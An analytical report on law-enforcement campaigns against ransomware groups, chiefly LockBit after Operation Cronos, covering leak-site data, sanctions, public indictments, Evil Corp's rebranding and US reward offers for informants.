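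On 7 May 2024 the police named LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian from Voronezh. Britain, the United States and Australia imposed sanctions on him, and the United States unsealed its charges and offered a reward of up to $10 million. The National Crime Agency brought the seized leak site back to publicise the case, according to its *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (2024). Prosecutors also gave some substance to the hint from February, alleging that Khoroshev contacted law enforcement after the takedown and offered his services if they would identify his competitors. LockBitSupp replied that the authorities had the wrong man and had not explained how they connected him to Khoroshev, according to Krebs on Security (2024). No court has tested the charges.

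The NCA used the same announcement to show that joining LockBit was a poor investment. Of the 194 affiliates, 148 had built an attack and 119 had negotiated with a victim. The other 75 had never negotiated, and 39 of the 119 seem never to have received a ransom. So up to 114 people paid thousands to join and apparently earned nothing.

It also showed that LockBitSupp had made a false claim about a children's hospital. After an affiliate attacked the hospital in December 2022, LockBitSupp apologised, supplied the decryption software for free and said that he had expelled the attacker. The affiliate actually stayed, built another 127 attacks and received several ransoms. This probably mattered more to victims wondering whether to take his word than to affiliates, who might even have liked his leniency.

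Israeli police arrested Rostislav Panev, an alleged LockBit developer, in August 2024, and the third phase of Cronos followed on 1 October. That phase brought four more arrests, as well as sanctions on an affiliate whom the authorities linked to Evil Corp, according to Albanian Daily News' *LockBit Power Cut*. LockBit had claimed that it did not work with Evil Corp.

### How other criminals reacted

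Trend Micro's researchers followed the criminal forums for two weeks. One user complained that the seizure had interrupted three of his attacks. A seller of access to company networks advertised that he would not work with anyone from LockBit, and another demanded money that he said he had lost in the operation. Rival groups wanted to know how the police had got in, and an operator of the ransomware group Snatch warned that they were all at risk.

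LockBitSupp responded by searching his affiliates' activity for infiltrators. He removed those who had never brought in a ransom and required new affiliates to pay a deposit. Both measures made sense for security, but they also made joining more expensive at a time when he needed recruits.

Some of this distrust predated the operation. Exploit and XSS, two of the most important Russian-language forums, had already banned LockBitSupp, and an access seller had publicly accused him of not paying properly. The bans made the police campaign more effective, because he could not use those forums to reassure his affiliates.

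LockBit had new sites within five days. On 24 February LockBitSupp listed fbi.gov as the first victim on the new leak site, but when the countdown ended he published a long statement and no FBI data. Some users took the new site as proof that the group had survived, while others suspected that the police were still running it. Even with working servers, affiliates have a serious problem if they cannot tell their operator from an undercover officer.

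### What happened on the leak site

The most detailed independent evidence comes from LockBit's own listings. *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle* (Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues, 2025) used a program that visited the leak site every six hours from 27 June 2023 to 10 December 2024 and recorded 1,856 victims. For each victim, the program noted the time left on the countdown, whether LockBit had published the data, any price displayed and when the listing disappeared.

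The researchers first saw 981 of the victims while the countdown was still running. LockBit later published data from 853 of them and removed the other 128 before the deadline, 45 of them immediately after the takedown. The researchers treat the remaining 83 removals as possible payments. They could not see payments, and a group may also remove a victim because the stolen data is worthless.

| Measure | Before Cronos | After Cronos |
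|---|---|---|
| New victims | Frequent countdown listings | Sharp drop in February 2024; surge on 10 May; plateau after August; steep, lasting fall after 1 October |
| Leak-site addresses | 9 | 7 from 24 February; 20 in August; 10 on 1 October; 7 from 7 October |
| Addresses for the negotiation site | Not recorded | 7 in February; 27 in October |
| Removals before the deadline | Widely spread, many more than 10 days early | Almost all in the last five days |

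The fall in new victims is the strongest sign of lasting damage, though Pa Pa and colleagues describe it in words and a chart and don't give monthly totals. Their other counts give a rough baseline. LockBit had already listed 789 of the 1,856 victims when monitoring began, so about 1,070 were added during the study, or roughly 60 a month. The rate before Cronos was presumably higher, since listings declined afterwards.

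The surge on 10 May came three days after the police named Khoroshev, and it included both new listings and victims that LockBit had removed and then relisted. The steepest lasting decline began after the October arrests. The researchers conclude that a single operation causes temporary disruption and that lasting effects may need follow-up, such as arrests and public naming. Their timeline is consistent with this, but it cannot show how much each police action contributed because several happened so close together.

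The number of addresses is weaker evidence. Each address led to a copy of the same site, so the count shows how easily LockBit could stay reachable but is a poor guide to how many attacks it could carry out. The researchers interpret the change from nine to seven as a loss of redundancy. But LockBit had 20 leak-site addresses in August and increased its negotiation-site addresses to 27 by October, so it could still build infrastructure when it wanted to.

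The change in the timing of removals is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.002 on a Mann–Whitney test, which compares two groups of numbers by rank). The researchers infer that victims took LockBit's threats less seriously and waited longer before paying. But shorter countdowns after the takedown could have produced a similar pattern.

Fake listings could also explain it. Trend Micro saw LockBit remove some victims just before their timers expired and suspected that it was padding the list, since a group with no stolen data to publish must delete a fake listing before the deadline. If so, some of the late payments counted in the study may never have happened.

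The operation also had mixed results for victims whose data LockBit had already stolen. Before Cronos, LockBit had listed 83 victims with a price on their data, about $905,000 on average. It did not relist 77 of them, but the other six reappeared without a price, so their data probably became free to download. Taking over the leak site did not remove files that LockBit had already published. A separate site stored them and stayed online throughout the monitoring, with data on about 708 victims.

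The study also covers only LockBit, so it cannot separate the effects of Cronos from changes affecting all ransomware groups. Leak sites mainly show victims who refuse to pay, so a group that persuades more victims to settle may list fewer names, although LockBit's damaged reputation makes that an unlikely explanation here.

### The police figures and the fake victims

In May 2024 the NCA reported that the average number of LockBit attacks in Britain each month had fallen by 73 percent since February. It said that other countries had also reported reductions and that the remaining attackers seemed less skilled. The agency was assessing its own operation, and it did not publish the monthly counts behind these claims. The period was also less than three months, which is short for judging a group that was still rebuilding.

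The NCA also reported that the number of active affiliates had fallen to 69, from the 194 on its earlier list. That comparison probably exaggerates the drop, because the list covered everyone investigators had identified as using LockBit's services up to February 2024, including 46 who had never built an attack. Measured against the 148 who had built one, the drop is 53 percent instead of 64 percent, and some of those 148 may have left long before the operation.

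LockBit's claims after the takedown were even less reliable. Trend Micro checked the 95 victims that the group posted in the weeks after Cronos against old listings and the dates on stolen files. More than two-thirds were earlier victims that LockBit had posted again. Others had recently appeared on rival groups' sites, mostly ALPHV's. The dates on some files suggested that someone had altered folders to make old data look new. LockBitSupp also seemed to favour victims from countries that had taken part in the operation.

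It was also suspicious that victims' names appeared in batches, as if one person were maintaining the list, because affiliates working separately would normally add names more steadily. Anyone who only counted the names would have concluded that LockBit had recovered within weeks.

Trend Micro's data from customers' computers also showed a clear drop in attacks. The company excluded attacks that used a leaked copy of LockBit's software, since anyone could have carried those out. In the first three weeks it found one small group of attacks by a possible LockBit affiliate, aimed at South Korea. The ransom demand in one conversation was $2,800, far below LockBit's usual demands. LockBit had demanded more than £60 million from Royal Mail in 2023.

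A separate count supports the view that the group had shrunk. NCC Group (2024), a British security company, attributed only 11 of June's 331 ransomware attacks to LockBit, about 3 percent. Secureworks had put the group's share in 2023 at about a quarter. The two companies use different data, but that explains little of so large a gap. The low June count also followed the May surge, which suggests that LockBit had been using up its stock of names to look busy.

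Trend Micro argues that LockBit would have recovered quickly from an ordinary takedown, and that the damage to its brand prevented this. That is plausible, because the group rebuilt its sites in five days but could not regain its former position. However, LockBit's growth had already stalled in 2023, its leader had lost access to two major forums, and further arrests followed. It is therefore uncertain how much of the decline came from exposure.

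### From LockBit 4.0 to LockBit 5.0

LockBit kept producing new versions of its software. Early in 2025 Foster told Computer Weekly that Britain had not seen a known LockBit attack for more than four months, and that he had never expected to completely eliminate the group. Greg Linares of the security company Huntress was less optimistic, saying his firm was starting to see the new LockBit 4.0 in use and that the group had turned to larger targets to recover its income and credibility. Both could be right, since Foster was talking mainly about Britain and Linares about attacks more generally.

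In late April 2025, information from LockBit 3.0 leaked and revealed organisations that the group had attacked. This second leak in 14 months was bad news for affiliates and victims who had hoped the group was more secure after Cronos. It also makes the effect of the police work harder to judge, because the leak may have caused some of LockBit's later weakness.

In December 2025 LockBit seemed to return in force, posting more than 110 victims in a month under the name LockBit 5.0, including 40 on 7 December and 54 on 26 December. The French technology site LeMagIT checked them in *Ransomware : comment LockBit met en scène son retour* (2026) and found that only 48 were new. Nearly 40 had already been revealed by the April leak, and others had appeared earlier on LockBit's old site or those of rivals such as Qilin.

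The 48 new claims also included attacks from before December. LeMagIT examined the files of about 20 of them and dated 18 attacks with confidence: two in August, six in September, six in October and four in November. LockBit had apparently saved up several months of victims and published them together. If the other new claims followed the same pattern, the group was adding about a dozen victims a month, compared with more than 60 before Cronos.

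At least some of the attacks were real. Milano Ristorazione, which provides school meals in Milan, reported a malware attack in late November, and LockBit listed it on 7 December. LockBit also removed three of the December victims, which may mean they paid. In February 2026, Help Net Security's *LockBit 5.0 ransomware expands its reach across Windows, Linux, and ESXi* reported that researchers at the security company Acronis had found the new version in active use. It can attack Windows and Linux computers as well as ESXi, software that runs many virtual machines on one server, so a single break-in could disable much of a company's network.

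LockBit ranked first among ransomware groups in 2023, with twice the share of its nearest rival. Techzine's *2025 was a new record year for ransomware* reports that it was outside NCC Group's top ten for all of 2025. It was apparently back among the ten most active groups in the first half of 2026. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026), using figures from the security company Check Point, reports that LockBit fell out of the top ten in the third quarter, having posted fewer victims in each successive quarter.

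LockBit was also missing from NCC Group's top three ransomware groups for October, which were The Gentlemen, N0n and Qilin, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter* (2026). N0n had existed only since September. Check Point's researchers suggest that affiliates who left LockBit after Cronos began working with rival groups and declined to return when it relaunched.

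## Public indictments and sanctions

American prosecutors charged LockBit's alleged leader in May 2024, though they had little prospect of seeing him in court because he was in Russia. They have brought many such cases. Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Persistent Enforcement*, counted 24 sets of charges since 2014 against 93 foreigners whom they had reason to link to state-backed hacking or online influence campaigns. Police had arrested 6 percent, or five or six people. Most of the defendants were not ransomware criminals, but the study is the fullest account of why prosecutors charge people they probably cannot arrest.

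### What an indictment does without an arrest

To get an indictment, federal prosecutors must persuade a majority of a grand jury, a panel of citizens, that there is probable cause to believe the suspect is guilty. They must also be ready to prove the case at a public trial. An official who blames a foreign government in a speech has to do neither, so charges tend to be more convincing. In 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures, and some security experts doubted it. In 2018 prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, and published extensive technical evidence that supported the FBI's claim. By then the argument was almost four years old and mattered little to policy.

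The published evidence can also help companies recognise the hackers' tools, although Hinck and Maurer concede that an ordinary technical alert would do this better.

Charges restrict a suspect's travel because he risks arrest in any country that might send him to the United States. They also give prosecutors a legal basis for requesting his extradition if he makes a mistake years later.

An indictment also warns banks, companies and other governments about the people it names. In November 2018 the United States charged two Iranians over ransomware attacks on the cities of Atlanta and Newark and on several hospitals. The US Treasury then sanctioned two other Iranians and, for the first time, published their Bitcoin wallet addresses, so American firms would know which payments to refuse.

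Publicly naming suspects can affect people who weren't charged. After several governments named officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, in October 2018, an investigative group used the names to find a vehicle registration list with 305 possible colleagues. Boyusec, a Chinese security company, disbanded a month after prosecutors published charges against three of its employees, though its staff could still do the same work elsewhere.

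Charges take time to prepare. Prosecutors did not charge the GRU officers accused of hacking the Democratic Party in 2016 until July 2018. Investigators' information may also come from spying, and a court might not accept it as evidence or the government might not want to reveal it. In 2014, after the United States first charged Chinese military hackers, the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith thought it would be very hard to prove the case at trial without revealing a lot about how the United States spies on China. Prosecutors avoid this problem as long as the defendants stay at home, because there is no trial.

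### Secret charges and public ones

A court can keep an indictment sealed until police have caught the suspect. The US case against Xu Zewei, a Chinese citizen accused of hacking for China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), dates from November 2023. Italian police arrested him in Milan on 3 July 2025, and the court unsealed the charges only after that, according to the US Department of Justice. The charges had been secret for 20 months, and he apparently thought it was safe to visit Italy. Italy extradited him in April 2026. The Straits Times' *Italy extradites suspected Chinese hacker wanted by US authorities* reports that his lawyer says the police have the wrong man and that China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "fabricating charges".

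Prosecutors who seal an indictment cannot use it to warn banks, inform victims or embarrass a government. This probably mattered little in Xu's case, because Microsoft had publicly described the main hacking campaign, known as Hafnium, in March 2021. When several people are charged, secrecy also helps prosecutors only until the first arrest. iTnews' *Alleged 'Hafnium' hacker-for-hire extradited to the United States* notes that Xu's co-defendant, Zhang Yu, is still at large, and he now knows about the charges.

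Having no charges ready can also be a problem. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four GRU officers who had come to the Netherlands to spy on the international chemical weapons watchdog. The Dutch expelled them, and the United States charged them publicly six months later. Hinck and Maurer think the likely reason the Dutch did not hand them over is that American prosecutors had no sealed charges prepared. That is uncertain, because the men carried diplomatic passports and the Dutch government said it had not been running a criminal inquiry.

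Hinck and Maurer advise prosecutors to unseal charges as soon as possible, so that the response comes while the hack still matters. This makes sense for a serving intelligence officer who rarely travels abroad except on official business, but less sense for a contractor like Xu or a young ransomware affiliate who has money and likes to holiday abroad.

British prosecutors will not charge a foreign hacker unless they have a reasonable chance of prosecuting him, according to a participant in a workshop on ransomware sanctions quoted in the RUSI paper *UK Sanctions Implementation and Strategy Taskforce* (MacColl, Mott and Saiz Erausquin, 2025). Britain therefore uses sanctions to name people whom the United States would indict.

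### Sanctions and the risk of paying

Britain first sanctioned ransomware criminals in February 2023, when it and the United States listed seven members of the group behind Trickbot and Conti. The National Crime Agency said the group had extorted at least £27 million from 149 British victims. Sanctions freeze a listed person's assets and usually bar him from visiting Britain. A Russian hacker may own nothing there, so the more important effect is on his victims, who break the law if they pay him without a licence.

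The RUSI workshop brought together 35 officials, police officers, lawyers, academics and people who help victims negotiate and pay. MacColl and colleagues report that a victim who wants to pay must make reasonable efforts to find out whether any of the money would reach a sanctioned person. A specialist firm usually does this by comparing wallet addresses, chat accounts, the ransomware's code and the wording of the ransom note with those of known criminals. The answer is often unclear, and one participant described the judgement as "rolling the dice".

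Britain and the United States have sanctioned individuals instead of whole ransomware brands, partly because they do not want to stop desperate victims from paying. But sanctions on an operator can still affect everyone who uses his ransomware. If he takes 20 percent of each ransom, every payment goes partly to him, so the whole brand may become "unpayable". Sanctions on an affiliate affect only his own attacks, and the victim may not know which affiliate is responsible.

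This may help explain why payments to LockBit fell after its leader was named. A workshop participant cited Chainalysis figures showing a 79 percent drop in the second half of 2024. Sanctions cannot explain the whole drop, because police had also damaged LockBit's systems and reputation. The group was also attacking fewer victims, so payments would have fallen even if each victim had been as willing to pay as before.

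Enforcement is weak. At the time of the workshop, no authority had fined anyone for breaking ransomware sanctions, although there were publicly known cases of alleged breaches. The Record's *British authorities have never detected a breach of ransomware sanctions* reports that the British agency responsible had never found an illegal payment, at a time when the list covered 29 people and five entities. It is more likely that the agency could not see the payments than that nobody had made any. One participant had refused to pay a ransom because he thought part of it would go to a sanctioned person, and the client found another firm willing to pay.

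Even so, participants said that victims and payment firms were afraid of penalties, and that the checks made victims hesitate. The workshop may give too favourable a picture, since careful firms were more likely to attend. The fear may also fade if the authorities never punish anyone.

### Evil Corp changes its name

Evil Corp adapted to sanctions by repeatedly changing its ransomware. The United States sanctioned the group in December 2019, in addition to the charges against its leader, Maksim Yakubets, and Igor Turashev. According to Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues*, this made it effectively illegal for American companies to pay Evil Corp. In early 2020, the group abandoned BitPaymer, the ransomware it had used since 2017. It introduced WastedLocker that May, Hades and Phoenix CryptoLocker between December 2020 and about March 2021, and later PayloadBIN and Macaw.

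A new name makes it harder for a victim to tell that the money will go to someone on a sanctions list. But the criminals also lose whatever reputation they had built with victims under the old name.

Other members gave up their own software and became affiliates of groups such as LockBit. In June 2022 the security company Mandiant reported that hackers linked to Evil Corp had done this. LockBit's administrator had good reason to object, because victims who believed the report might have refused to pay. He listed Mandiant as a victim on LockBit's leak site, but the supposed leak contained only a denial of the report. In October 2024 the British authorities identified one of the affiliates as Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, Yakubets's right-hand man. Arete's *Recent Sanctions Reveal LockBit and Evil Corp Links* reports that he was responsible for more than 60 builds of LockBit's ransomware and had tried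 to extort over $100 million.

The National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024) reports that the sanctions disrupted the group considerably. Evil Corp found it harder to collect ransoms, and many members abandoned online accounts and restricted their movements, though a former FSB official with family ties to Yakubets protected the senior ones inside Russia. The agency says the harm attributed to the group has fallen significantly since 2019, but it helped plan the 2019 action, so it was partly judging its own work. Participants in the RUSI workshop thought it unclear whether the group's ability to make money had changed dramatically.

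Both accounts fit a group that lost its independence but stayed in business. Ryzhenkov would normally have given LockBit a fifth of each ransom, a real cost but one he could easily afford. Britain, the United States and Australia sanctioned him only in 2024, almost five years after the first action against Evil Corp.

### Naming the members of Trickbot and Conti

German police have gone further than most in naming the people behind a group. They say the Trickbot group also used Conti, Ryuk and several other malware programs, and at times had more than 100 members. In May 2024, as part of Operation Endgame, they put the names and photographs of eight suspects on the EU Most Wanted list. heise online's *Operation Endgame* reports that seven were wanted as suspected members of Trickbot. The notices also described the suspects' jobs in the group. SecurityWeek reports that two of the men had presumably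 disguised the group's malware, and that one of them also maintained its private network.

A year later the Germans published 18 more wanted notices for alleged members of Trickbot and Qakbot, including Vitaly Kovalev, the suspected leader known as "Stern". All 18 were Russian citizens and therefore probably out of reach, as heise online's *Operation Endgame 2.0* points out. In the entries that The Hacker News (2025) reproduces, the nickname "Bentley" appears beside both Kovalev and Maksim Galochkin. The two may have shared an account, or investigators may not have been sure who used it. Linking a nickname to a person can be difficult, and most of these suspects will never have a trial at which to challenge the link.

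The police also addressed the criminals directly. Endgame's website opened in 2024 with a countdown to a series of animated videos styled like criminals' advertisements for their services. At least two contained a lot of Russian text, according to Krebs on Security (2024). Intel 471, a security company, says that the videos portrayed the criminals as nervous. In a later one, "Who is Odd?", the police asked for information about the hacker behind Emotet. They also used the site to invite criminals to make contact, telling them "you might need us", as Dark Reading reports. The police have since introduced a fourth "season" of the campaign in Russian, asking readers who is hiding the biggest secret.

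Public indictments are meant to make members of a criminal group suspicious of each other. A member who sees a colleague on a wanted poster may wonder who informed on him and consider talking to the police before someone else does.

There is little evidence that naming and sanctioning criminals works. One RUSI participant suggested naming members of Conti and Trickbot had made them less willing to attempt high-profile attacks. Another argued that key members of Conti, Evil Corp and LockBit had failed to regain their influence after being sanctioned. But participants accepted that it is hard to know when criminals feel vulnerable, even for investigators who can read their messages. Exposure did not end Trickbot's business, as the police had to act against its malware again a year after publishing the first eight names.

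### Do charges deter hackers who work for a state?

The main dispute about public charges concerns China. In May 2014 the United States charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) with stealing secrets from companies including Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and Alcoa. In September 2015 Presidents Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither country would hack to steal business secrets for its own companies. Security companies then reported a significant drop in Chinese theft from American firms, and many commentators gave the indictment some of the credit.

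Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, argue that the indictment deserved very little credit for the drop in hacking. A few officers lost the chance to travel, while China gained commercial secrets worth billions of dollars. They offer two other explanations for the drop. Chinese hackers had become better at hiding, and Xi's campaign against corruption had stopped some of them from stealing for personal gain. Some of the thefts in the 2017 and 2018 indictments took place after Xi's promise.

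They also argue that charges without punishment can make matters worse, because a government that publicises its losses and does little about them shows other countries that it is easy to rob. This is the least certain part of their argument, since nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened if the United States had kept quiet. Hinck and Maurer report the opposite worry among officials, that hackers would take a failure to charge them as permission.

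The two sides disagree less about deterrence than they seem to. Hinck and Maurer accept that charges do not appear to hurt foreign governments enough to make them stop. They value charges for other reasons, such as informing victims, disrupting hackers and persuading allies, and compare them to constant police work against organised crime. John Carlin, who oversaw the early cases at the Justice Department, similarly defends charges as part of a package of tools, according to Carnegie Endowment (2019).

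The events of 2014 and 2015 are better evidence for combining indictments with other measures than for relying on indictments alone. In June 2014 Canada arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had helped military hackers steal designs for American aircraft. His arrest got far less publicity than the charges against the five officers, but later reporting suggests Chinese officials took it more seriously. In April 2015 the US Treasury gained the power to sanction hackers, and by August the US government was openly preparing to use it against China. Xi made his promise a month later, so he may have been responding to the threat of sanctions, to Su's arrest, or to both.

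The improvement did not last. By early 2018, researchers were reporting more Chinese theft of trade secrets, and some thought the work had moved from the PLA to the MSS. If they were right, part of the earlier drop was only a shift from the agency the United States had charged to one it had not. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two people accused of working with the MSS over a 12-year hacking campaign. The US government used the case to accuse China of breaking the 2015 agreement, and twelve allies joined the condemnation. Their response is good evidence for Hinck and Maurer's claim that charges help to rally other governments. Goldsmith and Williams would reply that the agreement does little to restrain China if breaking it has so few consequences.

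Later cases mostly support the sceptics on deterrence. Xu's alleged hacking began in February 2020, the same month the United States charged four more PLA members over the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. The Hafnium campaign later compromised more than 12,700 American organisations, according to the FBI. FDD (2026), an American think tank, describes a marked increase in Chinese hacking operations and calls Xu's appearance in an American court rare. But the 2015 agreement covered only theft for commercial advantage, and the Hafnium hackers also searched mailboxes for information about American policymakers, which is ordinary spying. The increase therefore does not by itself show that China has returned to stealing business secrets on the old scale.

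A PLA officer follows orders, and his indictment has almost no effect on the government that gives them, whereas a ransomware criminal chooses his own work and loses his own money when victims stop paying. Hinck and Maurer similarly distinguish officials from the hackers whom governments hire, who have more freedom to refuse. American officials hope that charges will deter these hackers from working for foreign states, but Hinck and Maurer had found no clear evidence of this by 2020.

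## Reward offers

Prosecutors who have charged a hacker in Russia still need to find out who his partners are, or when he plans to travel. The US State Department offers to pay for such information through two programmes, Rewards for Justice and the Transnational Organized Crime Rewards Program. Both operate under the same section of the U.S. Code, *Department of State rewards program*.

### Two programmes under one law

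Rewards for Justice began in 1984 as a programme against terrorism. Congress extended the law to organised crime in 2013. The law's definition of organised crime covers any cross-border offence that carries at least four years in prison and is committed for financial or other material benefit, which easily includes ransomware.

The two programmes pay for different information about hackers. The organised crime programme can pay for a tip that leads to the arrest or conviction of a participant in any country, or that identifies or locates a group's leader. Rewards for Justice pays for identifying or locating a hacker who acts "at the direction or under the control of a foreign government". Malwarebytes, a security company, explained that this is why the Rewards for Justice offer on the Cl0p ransomware gang asked for information linking the gang to a foreign state.

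Almost anyone can claim a reward, but the statute excludes American and foreign officials who pass on information as part of their duties. The State Department's notices can be stricter. *Reward Offers Of Up To $11 Million* (Pigott, 2025), a statement by the department's deputy spokesperson, excluded all government officials and employees. An FSB officer who protects hackers may know more about them than anyone else, but under that wording he would have no reason to expect payment. Criminals can claim rewards, but the statute does not promise them immunity, so an affiliate would have to negotiate that separately with prosecutors.

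Informants depend on American officials to request their rewards. In the organised crime programme, a US agency or overseas post submits the request, and a committee from several agencies must agree on the payment by consensus, according to the U.S. State Department's *Transnational Organized Crime Rewards Program (TOCRP) Program Overview* (2023). Rewards for Justice uses a majority vote of a 13-member committee. The committee considers how serious the threat was, how much the tip helped and how much danger the informant and his family faced, according to the State Department inspector general's *Audit of the Process To Approve, Disburse, and Report Rewards for Justice* (2017).

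The Secretary of State must approve any reward above $100,000, and the normal maximum is $25 million. The Attorney General must also agree if the case falls under federal criminal law. In Rewards for Justice, the State Department usually sends the money to the agency that nominated the informant, which pays him and collects a signed receipt. The Secretary's decision is final, so an informant who receives less than he expected, or nothing, cannot challenge it in court.

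The law allows the Secretary of State to take whatever steps he thinks necessary to protect the recipient and his immediate family. In July 2021, Rewards for Justice offered money for information on foreign hackers who attack American critical infrastructure. The department opened a tip line on the Tor network and said that relocation and payment in cryptocurrency might be available, according to *Rewards for Justice Reward Offer for Information on Foreign Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021). Informants have no right to relocation.

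### The sums on offer

The best-known early offer was for Evgeniy Bogachev, whom prosecutors accuse of running GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking details. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reward Announced for Cyber Fugitive* set out the terms in February 2015. UPI (2015) reported that the reward was the highest ever for a cybercrime suspect and that the malware had infected more than a million computers and helped steal over $100 million.

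Rewards for information on ransomware groups have been larger. The department made its first offer on Conti in May 2022, weeks after the group disrupted Costa Rica's customs and tax systems. By then, Conti's victims had paid more than $150 million, according to *Reward Offers for Information to Bring Conti Ransomware Variant Co-Conspirators to Justice* (2022). That August, Rewards for Justice asked for information on five members known only by aliases such as "Tramp" and "Professor". VOA's *Reward for Information on Russian-Linked Cyber Criminals* reports that the United States suspected them of working with the Russian government.

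In February 2024 the U.S. State Department offered rewards for information on the Hive, ALPHV and LockBit ransomware groups at the same two rates, a higher one for leaders and a lower one for other participants. The terms are in the department's *Reward Offers for Information to Bring Hive Ransomware Variant Co-Conspirators To Justice* (2024) for Hive, Hogan Lovells' *U.S. State Department combats cybercrime with million-dollar reward offers* for ALPHV, and Anderson's *LockBit Ransomware Operation Disrupted by Law Enforcement; Decryptor Released* for LockBit. Other offers named individuals, including Mikhail Matveyev (NE Global, *Washington issues reward offer for Russian ransomware actor*) and the three Russians behind Media Land (Reuters, *US unseals charges, offers $10 million reward for info on Russian hackers*).

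| Date | Target | How officials described the target | Maximum reward | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Evgeniy Bogachev | Real name | $3m | U.S. Department of Justice |
| May 2022 | Conti leaders | Role in the group | $10m | CyberScoop |
| August 2022 | Five Conti members | Aliases | $10m | VOA |
| May 2023 | Mikhail Matveyev | Real name | $10m | NE Global |
| February 2024 | Hive | Role in the group | $10m for leaders, $5m for participants | U.S. State Department |
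| February 2024 | ALPHV | Role in the group | $10m for leaders, $5m for participants | Hogan Lovells |
| February 2024 | LockBit | Role in the group | $10m for leaders, $5m for participants | Anderson |
| September 2025 | Volodymyr Tymoshchuk and other leaders of three ransomware operations | Real name for Tymoshchuk, role for the others | $10m for Tymoshchuk, $1m for the others | Pigott |
| July 2026 | Three people behind Media Land | Real names | $10m | Reuters |

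### What the department has paid

Rewards for Justice has paid over $250 million to more than 125 people since 1984, according to Michigan Public's *Will Luigi Mangione's tipster get the $60K reward?* (2024). That is about $2 million each. The inspector general found 19 payments totaling $22.7 million between the 2013 and 2015 financial years, an average of $1.2 million. Most recipients gave information about terrorism.

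Sophos' *US offers reward up to $10 million for information* gave the same total after the Conti offer of August 2022. The published total therefore did not rise for more than two years, although Rewards for Justice advertised for tips about hackers throughout. The department may not have updated it.

The organised crime programme has probably paid much less than the older narcotics programme, which had paid more than $130 million to 129 people by January 2019. VOA reported a later joint total of just over $135 million for the two programmes. If the figures are comparable, the organised crime programme had by then paid less than $10 million across all the crimes it covers. This was probably before most of the large ransomware offers.

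There is no publicly known payment for a tip about a cybercriminal. In September 2022 Bryan Vorndran, then head of the FBI's cyber division, said that using Rewards for Justice against hackers had "born fruit", but the FBI would not elaborate. CyberScoop's *State Department bounty program for cybercriminal tips has 'born fruit'* reports that the State Department has a blanket policy against confirming such payouts. Secrecy protects informants, but it also prevents a criminal who is considering informing from finding out whether anyone like him has been paid.

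### An informant's decision

Suppose a member of a ransomware group is thinking about reporting his boss. He expects a reward *R* and has a probability *p* of receiving it. He would give up income *E*. There is a probability *q* that the group or the local police find out, and *C* is the harm he would then suffer from prison or violence, expressed in money. On these terms, informing pays if

*pR* > *E* + *qC*.

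The advertised maximum is a poor guide to *R*, since past recipients averaged $1 million to $2 million. But older offers often had lower maximums, so a good tip about a ransomware leader might earn more than that.

The chance of payment depends heavily on the wording of the offer. The reward for a LockBit affiliate required an arrest or conviction. If the affiliate never left Russia, an accurate tip about his name and address would probably earn nothing. The reward for LockBit's leader required only his identification or location, so an informant could earn it even if he stayed in his home country.

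The table below compares three possible informants. It assumes that exposure would be as bad for each of them as losing $5 million, and that the one still working for the group would lose $300,000 in income. These figures and the chances of exposure are invented.

| Informant | Chance of exposure | Expected cost of informing | Chance of payment needed if the reward is $2m | Chance needed if it is $10m |
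|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works for the group and lives in Russia | 5% | $550,000 | 27.5% | 5.5% |
| Has left the group but lives in Russia | 5% | $250,000 | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Has left both the group and Russia | 1% | $50,000 | 2.5% | 0.5% |

On these assumptions, an insider who has left Russia would accept odds 11 times worse than one still working there. He is also more likely to be paid, because he can meet investigators, prove what he knows and perhaps testify. He can spend the money too, whereas a programmer in St. Petersburg with a sudden $2 million would have to explain it to his neighbours, his bank and perhaps the FSB. An insider who is still in Russia but able to leave is in a similar position to one who has left, if American officials agree to move him before anyone suspects him. Even an informant abroad may be vulnerable if he has relatives in Russia.

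Income matters too, because a leader earning millions has little reason to inform for money. The LockBit affiliates who apparently never received a ransom have the least to lose, but many probably knew their operator only by a nickname. Salaried staff, like those Conti employed, may be better prospects because they worked with the leaders every day without sharing in most of the profits.

Informants can have motives other than money. Prosecutors allege that Khoroshev offered to help the authorities in return for his competitors' identities. Allan Liska, an analyst at Recorded Future, told CyberScoop that he would not be surprised if the rewards had led to the capture of Conti members, partly because the group was so unpopular, but he cited no case.

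An informant can also be an outsider. The State Department promoted the Conti offer at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, on casino chips printed with QR codes. Researchers who attend such conferences sometimes identify the person behind a nickname using old accounts and leaked databases. They have no criminal income to lose and usually live far from the gang.

### Making members suspect each other

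A reward may also damage a group even if nobody claims it. Brett Callow, then an analyst at the security company Emsisoft, predicted that the Conti offer would "create fear and paranoia" and make it harder for members to work together. A leader with a $10 million reward on him has to consider that any colleague who knows his real name could sell it.

Criminals' own words provide little evidence of this effect. Conti's internal chats leaked in early 2022, before the department's first reward offer on the group, so they cannot show how members reacted to it. The LockBit offer came within a day or so of the group's public takedown. Affiliates and LockBitSupp grew more suspicious afterwards, which fits Callow's prediction, but the police had just shown that they were inside LockBit's systems, and that alone could explain the suspicion.

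A reward that nobody claims can even make its target look safe. LockBitSupp presumably doubled the bounty on his own name to show how safe he felt, and an official offer that goes unclaimed for years might give the same impression.

### Offers on people whose names were already public

Some offers sought information that the public did not have. In February 2024, for example, nobody outside the investigation could say for certain who led LockBit. The police named him 11 weeks later, but by then they had his servers, and they have not disclosed whether a tip helped.

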